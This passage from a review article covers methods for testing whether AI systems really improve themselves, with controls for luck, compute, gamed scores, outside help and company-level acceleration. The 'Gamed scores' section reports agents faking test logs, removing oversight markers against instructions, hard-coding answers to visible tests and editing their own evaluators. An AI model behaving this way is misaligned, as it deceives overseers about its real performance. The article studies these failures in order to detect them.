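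| True difference in final grade | Runs per agent | Proposals in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 6 | 600 |
| 0.010 | 17 | 1,700 |
| 0.005 | 64 | 6,400 |
| 0.002 | about 390 | about 39,000 |

An average accepted rewrite in the main run raised the grade by about 0.011, so a difference of 0.010 is roughly one extra successful rewrite. Detecting a difference of that size would take 17 runs per agent. At the pace of the main run, the 1,700 proposals would take nearly 140 days, although the runs could be done in parallel. Confirming the observed difference of 0.002 would take far more runs, and so small a difference would hardly matter.

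The researchers also report no obvious sign that AIDE₄₇ was worse than AIDE-human at running the loop, but this is weak reassurance. With the same assumed σ, the 95% confidence interval extends from an advantage of 0.025 for AIDE-human to one of 0.021 for AIDE₄₇. The entire main run raised the grade by 0.075, so either system could be ahead by roughly a third of that gain.

Grading each final agent more times would remove some of the noise, but not the part that comes from the search itself. The same outer agent can pursue different ideas from the first few steps of each run, and only more runs can average out that variation.

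### A robot agent that rewrites its own method

Runs take fewer resources if the system improves something smaller than a research agent. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) used an agent that controls a simulated robot arm and can change only short texts. The agent uses a language model with fixed weights, which it can call up to 14 times per task. Before each task, such as sorting objects or building a tower, it reads a list of rules and facts.

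A proposer studies failed tasks and rewrites the rules and facts. It follows a "method text", which explains how to analyse failures and what makes a good rule. The system can also rewrite the method text, which changes how the proposer works. In this part of the study, the same language model controlled the arm, wrote the rules and rewrote the method text.

In the first attempt, none of the three new methods did better than the original. Rules written with the original method passed 117 of 144 tests, and those written with the new methods passed 110 to 112. The new methods had filled up with instructions that belong in the rules, such as how high this particular robot should hover. Yang and Xu then banned any mention of the robot's tools, body parts or movements from the method text and started again.

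In the second attempt, one of three new methods passed 112 of 144 tests, compared with 83 for the original, and the system adopted it. But the original method, with slightly different wording, had passed 117 in the first attempt. It did worse in the second because one of its two runs happened to produce poor rules, so the new method's lead could have been due to chance.

Yang and Xu had planned a fresh comparison to check this. They gave each method three new runs, all with the same basic starting instructions and budget. They then tested the resulting rules on two sets of held-out tasks, which required new combinations of skills. The table shows passes out of 99.

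| Method | Run | First held-out set | Second held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 42 | 33 |
| Original | 2 | 82 | 72 |
| Original | 3 | 42 | 33 |
| New | 1 | 79 | 81 |
| New | 2 | 84 | 75 |
| New | 3 | 66 | 58 |

Yang and Xu conclude that three runs per method can't settle whether the new method is better than the original. Each run produced one set of rules, and all the tests of that set share its strengths and weaknesses. Their main analysis is a permutation test on the six runs, which gives one-sided p-values of 0.15 for the first set of tests and 0.10 for the second. The new method looks clearly better if every test counts as separate evidence. It passed 63 more tests than the original on the first set, with a 90% interval from 40 to 86, and 76 more on the second.

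The new method seems to succeed more often than the original, but not to score higher when it does. All three of its runs improved on the basic instructions, while two of the original method's runs rejected every change and ended with the basic instructions. The original method's one successful run passed 82 and 72 tests on the two test sets, about as many as the new method's average. If the variation in these few runs is typical, confirming a difference of this size on the first set would take about 12 runs per method.

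Yang and Xu had also decided in advance that the new method's rules must not cause more unsafe events than the original's. The arm touched the table twice under rules from the new method and never under rules from the original, so the new method failed this requirement. This doesn't show that the new method is more dangerous, because both contacts came from one set of rules. Agents with the basic instructions also ran out of model calls more often, so they had fewer chances to touch anything.

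In principle, this design provides good evidence of a recursive gain, because the system wrote the new improver and both improvers began from matched starting points. But it has no control to test whether the system's own experience helped. The model might have written an equally good method without reading the records of its earlier runs, especially since the researchers had told it to avoid details about the robot.

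### A two-round test for robots

Luo and colleagues propose a control that would fill this gap. An improver revises itself with and without what it learned from earlier repairs. The control is in R2, the second part of a test whose first part, R1, checks that the improver has got better by learning from those repairs.

Suppose a robot keeps dropping objects because its reward program counts a slipping grasp as a success. The improver is an editor that rewrites reward programs. It keeps notes on which past edits worked and why, which Luo and colleagues call repair knowledge. Let I₀ be the editor without these notes and I₁ the same editor with them. Both receive the same new failures, F, and each writes a new reward program. A robot then learns from each program, with the same starting skills and number of practice trials, and J is its success afterwards. In slightly simplified notation, R1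 is

J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F)).

For R2, the editor revises itself using a further set of repair records, producing I₂ with its notes and I₂′ without them. The requirement is

J(I₂(F)) > max{J(I₁(F)), J(I₂′(F))}.

Some invented results show why the last term matters. Robots succeed in 50% of trials after learning from I₀'s reward programs, 58% with I₁, 66% with I₂ and 67% with I₂′. The editor passes R1, and I₂ is 8 points better than I₁. But the editor fails R2, because it did just as well when it revised itself without the notes. The further improvement must have come from the new records or the foundation model, not from anything the editor had learned earlier.

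This frozen-knowledge control tests whether the revision was good because of the lessons from earlier repairs, which the fixed-improver controls for the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents could not test. Both versions have to use the same foundation model, tools and budget.

Researchers can easily freeze knowledge stored in a file of notes by restoring an older copy. Freezing knowledge stored in the improver's weights is harder, because restoring old weights would also bring back the old editor, and I₂ and I₂′ would no longer be revisions of the same parent. Luo and colleagues say R2 would need a different control in that case.

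The new failures must also differ from everything the improver has seen. HARBOR, a robot-training system in the review, redesigned a reward in 30 minutes, with a result comparable to that of an earlier run on the same task that had taken 4 hours. But the system may have remembered what worked, and there was no run with its memory frozen.

Software experiments have come closer to these controls. The review describes SpecRSI, which trains its improver on completed searches. When the old and new improvers worked on the same program, the new one improved it by 6.9 percentage points and the old one by 5.7, although training resources were unequal in some of the paper's comparisons. In VERSE, another system, a coding agent's optimizer could revise its own prompts and tools. The resulting agent solved 41.05% of held-out tasks, compared with 39.20% for an agent from a fixed optimizer. Each version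 was run only once, so a gap of less than two points could easily be due to chance.

For robots, the main obstacle is the number of physical trials. Each repetition of the test requires four robots to learn separately, one for each of I₀, I₁, I₂ and I₂′. (I₁'s result is used in both parts.) Luo and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1,200 practice trials, based on the training budget of FIERCE, an existing robot-learning method. The estimate leaves out final evaluations, resets and tests on other kinds of failure. It also assumes that simulations or stored data have already narrowed each editor's proposals to one.

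At two minutes per trial, 1,200 trials would take 40 hours of robot time. One repetition would prove little, because if all four editors were equally good, chance alone would satisfy both R1 and R2 one time in eight. Even if the results separated completely, a two-sided p-value below 0.05 for either part of the test would require at least four repetitions, or 4,800 trials.

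## False positives from luck, extra computation and gamed scores

A matched start prevents an improver from looking better just because it had an easier agent to work on. Its successors can still score higher for reasons unrelated to its skill, such as luck, extra computation, exploiting a flaw in the scoring, or outside help for the system.

### Luck

Suppose a system produces 100 agents that are all equally good. Each has a 50% chance of solving any task, and the system tests every agent on 60 tasks. The standard deviation of an agent's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent will score about

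50 + 2.51 × 6.5 ≈ 66%.

It appears 16 points better than it is. On new tasks, its expected score is 50%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. With 1,000 agents, the best agent's score would be about 21 points too high. Testing 100 agents on 600 tasks instead of 60 would reduce the error to about 5 points. Chen and colleagues use the same calculation as a reference point for self-improvement loops, but warn that it assumes independent errors. If all 100 agents solved the same 30 tasks and failed the other 30, they would all score 50%, and picking the top score would not inflate it.

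*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in loops where small language models rewrote their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of selection tasks. Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 tasks that the loop never used. With 16 selection tasks, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection tasks than on the unused ones. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

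In one of these experiments, a model sorted bank customers' questions by topic. With 16 selection tasks, its score on those tasks rose 12.5 points, while its accuracy on the unused tasks hardly changed.

Luck may also make a loop stall. When a version wins by luck, later versions have to beat its inflated score, and if the loop keeps reusing the same tasks, a version that is really better may score lower. Hu and Tang found a pattern consistent with this, though they didn't establish the cause.

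None of the stricter rules for accepting changes that Hu and Tang tried did better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher. A standard significance test rejected so many useful changes that it lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on one task. It was more useful to correct the measurement by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh tasks, which removed the average bias and took only a tenth as many evaluations as a loop with 16 selection tasks. A single check of this kind was still typically off by about 6 points, so confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred tasks.

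When two improvers submit the same number of agents and the best is chosen using the same number of tasks, luck inflates both results by similar amounts and mostly cancels out. But suppose the old improver submits 20 agents and the new one submits 100, all equally good. In the example with 60 tasks, the new improver's best agent would appear about 4 points better than the old one's, which looks just like a second-order gain.

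Running the winner again on the same tasks removes only some of the luck. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined searches for harnesses that solve competition mathematics problems. Each search picked its winner after three evaluations. When the researchers evaluated the winners ten times, the scores fell even on the problems used to select them. On a separate set of problems, all the winners did worse than a simple harness that asks the model several times and takes a majority vote.

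The order of the tasks can also matter. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) retested agents that keep notes as they work through a series of tasks. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%. Testing on fresh tasks at the end of a single run would not reveal this kind of luck, so evaluators have to run the whole loop several times.

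Such repetition is uncommon. Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' collection that call their own systems recursively self-improving, only 20 properly tested the results of two or more complete runs. Fifty-four (60%) tested the result on tasks not used for selection, though that figure may be too high, since the share was 45% in a sample that people checked. Seventeen had a null control, such as a loop with shuffled feedback, which shows how large a gain selection can produce by itself.

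### Extra computation

A revised agent may do better because it does more work on each task. Suppose the original agent solves a task 30% of the time. Its successor makes five independent attempts and submits one that passes the tests, if there is one. It succeeds

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

of the time, without being any better at a single attempt.

The simplest control is repeated sampling, which gives the original agent the same number of attempts. If there are no tests to identify a correct answer, the agent can submit its most common one. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) applies this control to Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer. Three rounds of criticism take seven calls to the model, so the fair comparison is with seven separate attempts. On models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, Self-Refine did worse than repeated sampling when both used the same number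 of tokens.

Tests of an improver need to match both the budget each agent uses on a task and the budget the improver uses to produce the agent. Researchers can measure both in money, tokens or time, but each unit has drawbacks. Money can cover everything, including the computers that run the tests, but prices change. Token counts are more stable, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and the counts leave out the computation used to run code. Time limits favour methods that can do many things at once. With the same $20 budget, the simple sampling methods of Gideoni and colleagues took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve, a more complex search, took about ten.

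How much of its budget each agent uses also matters. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment where AI agents try to improve a language model. Each agent could spend about $2,500 across five benchmarks, but they spent between $162 and $2,084. Spending did not explain the ranking, but readers can check this only when researchers report what each agent spent.

Counting attempts is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from 600 runs in which a language model repeatedly edited programs to raise their scores. An edit used about six times as many tokens as independently writing a new program from the task description, because the edit prompt included earlier programs. When both methods had the same number of tokens, editing beat writing new programs by 5% or less in 12 of 15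 comparisons.

Editing won the other three comparisons by 23% to 28%. All three used the same geometry problem, where many small changes could keep improving a good program. Editing was still improving when the comparisons ended, while sampling had nearly stopped, so a larger budget might have widened the gap. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same team found that the ranking of search methods changes with the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with 40 runs.

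Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per problem. Independent sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four. A version that also showed the model some of its earlier programs did at least as well on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so these counts are rough. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for programs that solve scheduling and planning problems. One attempt by a language model improved 64 of 150 test cases, and the best of five attempts improved 101. An agent that diagnosed and repaired its own programs had no clear advantage over the five separate attempts.

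In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a system closer to the self-modifying agents in earlier sections. An agent revised its own harness over five rounds, using its results on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table shows the average share of tasks solved with three foundation models.

| Method | With access to the tests | Without access to the tests | Held-out tasks |
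|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 67.6% | 68.2% | 63.2% |
| Original harness, five attempts | 82.0% | 72.3% | – |
| Revised harness, one attempt | 69.7% | 67.4% | 63.2% |

Five attempts with the original harness did much better than one attempt with the revised harness. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the revised harness, because the agent could reuse it on later tasks without repeating the revisions. The held-out tasks are a better test of that benefit, and the revised harness did no better than the original on them.

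The results were very different in long games, where the agents had more to learn. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games with unexplained rules, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, skills and tools during play. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Agents were limited to 2,000 actions per game with either kind of harness, but this limit didn't cover the tokens used to revise the harness. In another set of games, with a 12-hour limit, the average gains were 13% and 8.5%. The agents adapted to one game at a time, so the experiments don't show that their revisions would help in other games.

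None of these comparisons tests an old improver against a new one. A fair test would give the old improver as many tokens or dollars as the new one used, and give the resulting agents equal budgets on each task. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve training algorithms, similarly reruns the original code on the same hardware, with the same 12-hour limit and evaluator. The baseline should also get as much tuning as its competitor, as the tests of learned optimizers showed. Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' collection, 78 compared their system with a baseline whose budget was at least partly comparable, but only 33 matched the budget.

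### Gamed scores

An agent can also raise its score by exploiting the way it is measured. Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote fake logs showing that their code had passed tests they had never run. The logs then became part of the agents' own input, so the agents went on as if the code worked.

Zhang and colleagues tried to have the system solve this problem itself. They used markers in the logs to detect faked tool use and rewarded agents for avoiding it. Some agents improved, but others removed the markers despite instructions not to. The detector then reported success because the markers it relied on were gone. A fixed scoring rule can therefore still be gamed if it relies on records that the agent can change.

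*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes the results of their earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which measured how common reward hacking is. Agents using three foundation models spent 100 steps improving each of 43 GPU kernels and ten solutions to programming-contest problems.

The agents saw a public score, and the researchers kept a private one. For kernels, the public score was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the private score was the speed of a training program that used it, as in the test of AIDE². For contest problems, the private score covered many more test cases than the public one. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not. By this measure, the rate was 73.8% for kernels and 46.8% for contest problems.

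These rates don't measure deliberate cheating, since a kernel may be faster by itself without speeding up a whole training program, and a contest solution may do well on a few public cases by luck. Such results would still mislead anyone who judged the agents by the public score. The problem also grew with longer searches. On the kernels, the share of tasks with a public improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100.

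As a remedy, the researchers had the model review its search history for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. If it found any, later prompts included a warning. The table shows the rate of reward hacking for different review schedules.

| When the model reviewed its work | GPU kernels | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
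| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two self-review schedules reduced reward hacking on kernels by 17 to 19 points, but neither clearly reduced it on contest problems, and one increased it a lot there. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't. Self-review is not yet a reliable way to reduce reward hacking. Reward hacking doesn't always increase, though. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, it fell as AIDE² rewrote its agents.

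*SpecBench* includes a more blatant case, in which an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into computer instructions. The search first produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later replaced this with a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, so a search that used only visible scores selected it.

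Testing programs on new tasks easily exposes memorized answers, but not flaws in the scoring rule. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions. The best program scheduled only three, which the scorer accepted, and scored 5.06 times as high as the best independently sampled program. The same trick would probably work on 300 new transactions. When the researchers required programs to schedule all of the transactions, the ratio fell to 1.02.

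An independent grader is therefore as important as new tasks, particularly when a language model does the grading. Suppose that a loop learns to write answers that its judge overrates. If a second judge shares a fraction λ of that bias, Chen and colleagues show that on average

measured gain = true gain + λ × rise in the first judge's bias.

If the first judge overrates the answers by 10 points more than before and λ is 0.5, the second judge's scores will show 5 points of improvement that aren't real. Using another company's model as the second judge doesn't guarantee that λ is zero. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model learned to produce wrong answers that its own judge accepted, and other companies' models accepted them too.

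When a system edits its own evaluator, its scores before and after the edit measure different things. Suppose an agent passes 30 of 60 tests (50%), then deletes 15 of the tests it failed, calling them faulty. It now passes 30 of 45 (67%), although the agent itself hasn't changed.

Some tests are faulty, so banning such edits would not always be right. Wang and colleagues used a version of Terminal-Bench in which 28 of the 89 tasks had been repaired. The solution is to test the old and new agents with both versions of the evaluator. If the old agent also scores 67% on the new tests, the edit explains the whole rise. Someone also has to keep an evaluator that the system can't edit, or nobody can check whether the new tests are better. The system changed its own evaluator in 14 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues collected, and 8 of those 14 had no fixed outside reference for these changes.

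### Outside help

A laboratory may give its system a newer foundation model and then credit the improver with the resulting gains. *RSIGym* reports an improvement index of 0.21 with the model Sol 6 and 0.33 with the newer Sol 6.1, in the same environment and with the same spending limit.

Freezing the foundation model is the simplest control, and Zhang and colleagues did so in *Hyperagents*. If that is impossible, because the provider has withdrawn the old model, for example, researchers can at least rerun the old improver with the new model. When both models are available, they can test all four combinations. Here are some invented gains from a matched start:

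| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old improver | 5 points | 8 points |
| New improver | 6 points | 9 points |

The gain rises from 5 points with the original system to 9 with the latest one. The new model accounts for 3 of those 4 extra points and the new improver for only 1, but a comparison of just those two systems would show only the total increase.

Human help is harder to separate because people often provide it informally. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program from the early 1980s, could revise its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its results and removed unproductive rules by hand. A log of every human edit, restart and discarded run would let others repeat the experiment without that help, or give the same help to both improvers.

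People also help before a run begins, through the instructions they write and the way they set up the problem. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints, such as placing circles of different sizes at the corners and edges. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve reached the best earlier result in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. This difference could easily be due to chance. The effect of human help is much clearer on a mathematical problem where lower values are better. Every search improved the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem by hand, every method reached 0.3482 on the same budget, an improvement about 20 times as large.

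A system may find published solutions online, or its foundation model may have memorized them from its training data. Wang and colleagues tested a system that normally includes an agent to search for existing harnesses designed for the benchmark. They switched this agent off because otherwise a better harness might have been someone else's work.

A model without internet access can still reproduce solutions from its training data. To prevent this, Gideoni and colleagues used models whose training data ended in January 2025, several months before the results they were trying to match were published. If researchers repeat the experiment with a newer model, its training data may include those results, and they could credit the improver with gains that came from the model's better reasoning and its memory of the solutions. Using new problems, or old ones with important details changed, reduces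 this risk.

Researchers can freeze the model version, starting memory and instructions, and block internet access. They can log anything that changes during the run, including human edits and material the agent retrieves. Swapping one input at a time between the old and new systems then shows how much each contributed. The table lists the main controls.

| Explanation | Typical sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
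| Luck | The winner's score falls on new tasks | Fresh evaluation on new tasks, and several complete runs |
| Extra computation | The original does as well with the same budget | Matched money, tokens or time, with repeated sampling as a baseline |
| Gamed scores | The score rises but real-world results don't | Hidden tests of realistic use, an independent grader and records the agent can't edit |
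| Edited evaluator | The old agent's score also changes under the new tests | Both agents tested with both evaluators, plus one the system can't edit |
| Newer foundation model | The old improver also does better with the new model | The same frozen model for both improvers, or all four combinations |
| Human help | Gains follow human edits, hints or reformulations | A complete log, and a rerun without the help or with equal help for both |
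| Recalled or retrieved solutions | Success on published problems but not on new or altered ones | No internet access, and problems newer than the model's training data |

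## Looking for the effect in a company's AI research

A company whose AI models help build their successors is also a self-modifying system, one that includes people, computers and money. Nobody can return the company to its state of a year ago and let it develop again with an older model, so the evidence is observational. This evidence is as ambiguous as a single agent's progress curve, and growth in staff and computing power could also explain any acceleration.

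### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff or training compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable AI with half the computation.

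Two feedback loops affect how fast A grows. In the short loop, past progress directly affects how much new progress researchers make. In the longer one, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the two loops add up. Acceleration sustains itself if

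a + b × c > 1,

where a is the direct effect of A on the amount of new progress, b is the effect of A on the models' capabilities, and c is the effect of those capabilities on the amount of new progress. If the total is exactly 1, a 1% higher A brings 1% more progress, so efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, and growth slows unless research effort keeps rising.

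Suppose three companies have a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, and their efficiency is growing by 10% a month. Their staff and computing power stay fixed. They differ only in how much their models help with research.

| | No help from AI | Some help | Strong help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of capabilities on progress (c) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Total (a + b × c) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Monthly growth at the start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
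| After efficiency has doubled | 6.6% | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| After efficiency has risen eightfold | 2.9% | 6.6% | 15.2% |

Only the third company is above the threshold. In the second, each model is a better research assistant than the one that helped build it, which is a recursive gain. By the last row, the second company's efficiency is growing more than twice as fast as it would without AI, but that growth is slowing. AI can therefore double the speed of a company's research even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

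To estimate where real companies stand, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three numbers. One is the growth in efficiency relative to the growth in research effort, which they set to 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. Another is how much capability rises with efficiency. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that an equal increase in efficiency has the same effect.

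The third number, how much research effort rises with capability, would then have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make research at Anthropic, which makes both, about 15% more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on this third number, but a generous estimate is possible. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold increase over 16 points is only about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold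 increase over the same 16 points. They conclude that the loop is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. One cited estimate puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other values unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the generous estimate of 9%. But research effort may now be growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew ninefold a year, the threshold would be about 31% per point.

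The 9% is also an average. If the first eight points made engineers only 1.2 times as productive and the next eight raised this to 4 times, the recent return would be close to the 15% threshold. That figure would still overstate the effect on research as a whole, because engineers' work is only one input to it.

A loop that rises above the threshold may not stay there. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computation to zero, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also consider it plausible that progress will accelerate only on tasks that are easy to check, such as optimizing code.

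A single company may also be the wrong unit to study. In Burtsev's related model, improvements can pass between companies. Suppose a sustained acceleration requires a feedback strength of at least 1, and each of two companies gets 0.6 from its own improvements and 0.5 from its rival's. Neither company can sustain an acceleration alone, but the two can together because their combined feedback strength is 1.1.

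### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied research inside Anthropic and published the results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. (Cunningham also works at METR.) According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

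METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The data included models Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that analysts can place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most employees got access to each model. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

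The table compares the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, using the figures in Bot Mutiny's summary.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

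The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so it is hard to tell a slight acceleration from a near tripling using the benchmark scores alone. This is a real example of the problem of choosing a scale for a progress curve.

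METR considered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and weaken the case that Anthropic sped up. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would leave that case largely intact.

The unreleased models strengthened that case. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models continued the faster trend, and including the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

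METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are close to the quantities the feedback model needs. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

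METR was free to state its conclusions and to say where redactions mattered. Outsiders therefore have an independent opinion from people who saw the data, but they can't redo the analysis. Brinsa reports that the METR team was not unanimous about the doubling.

### Separating AI's help from computing power and staff

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Public figures show how much faster compute would have had to grow. The ECI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so compute that grows by the same percentage every year produces a straight line, and compute bends that line upwards only if its growth speeds up. Suppose training compute had been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If algorithmic efficiency kept growing at that rate, compute would have to grow 48-fold a year to double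 the pace of progress. An analyst with access to the company's records would almost certainly notice such an increase.

Other causes are harder to exclude. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled, for example, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the extra 1.0. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR had headcounts, but these don't show how much a particular group of new researchers contributed.

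Computing power also has a second use. Besides training finished models, companies run many experiments to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses an equation by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

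software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% gives AI a share of 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could reasonably call the whole increase an effect of AI. But measuring a second-order gain means comparing improvers on the same budget, so Tadepalli is right to exclude the extra compute there.

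METR judged that factors other than AI probably contributed a lot to the faster pace in late 2025, when the trend changed, and much less by October 2026. Yet its main analysis fits a single faster pace to the whole period. If AI's contribution grew while the pace stayed the same, the other factors must have faded at about the same time. If they didn't fade, the pace should have risen during the period, which a single average wouldn't show. The published evidence doesn't show which happened.

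### A threshold of two

Whether the true figure is 1.8 or 2.2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), meeting the threshold requires progress to be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI and not from compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Shortly before the report came out, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

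One reason for doubt is that METR compared the recent pace with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. A faster baseline would lower the ratio.

Anthropic's own estimates were also close to the threshold of 2. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, according to the company's August risk report, AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Reasonable analyses of AECI range from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible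 that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

An earlier risk report, from February, relied partly on a staff survey. In a review published in May 2026, METR agreed with the report's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results, but found its evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also said the argument overlooked the possibility, now the main subject of the debate, that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

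### What other company indicators measure

Companies publish many other figures on how AI contributes to their research. Most of them measure how much people use AI or how well it does its tasks, and none by itself establishes a recursive gain.

| Indicator | What it measures | How it could rise without a recursive gain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | How much coding people delegate | Engineers delegate more, but research goes no faster |
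| Code merged per engineer | Volume of code | AI writes longer or less useful code |
| Research tasks completed unaided | Success on the tasks people assign | People built the better model by themselves, or assign easier tasks |
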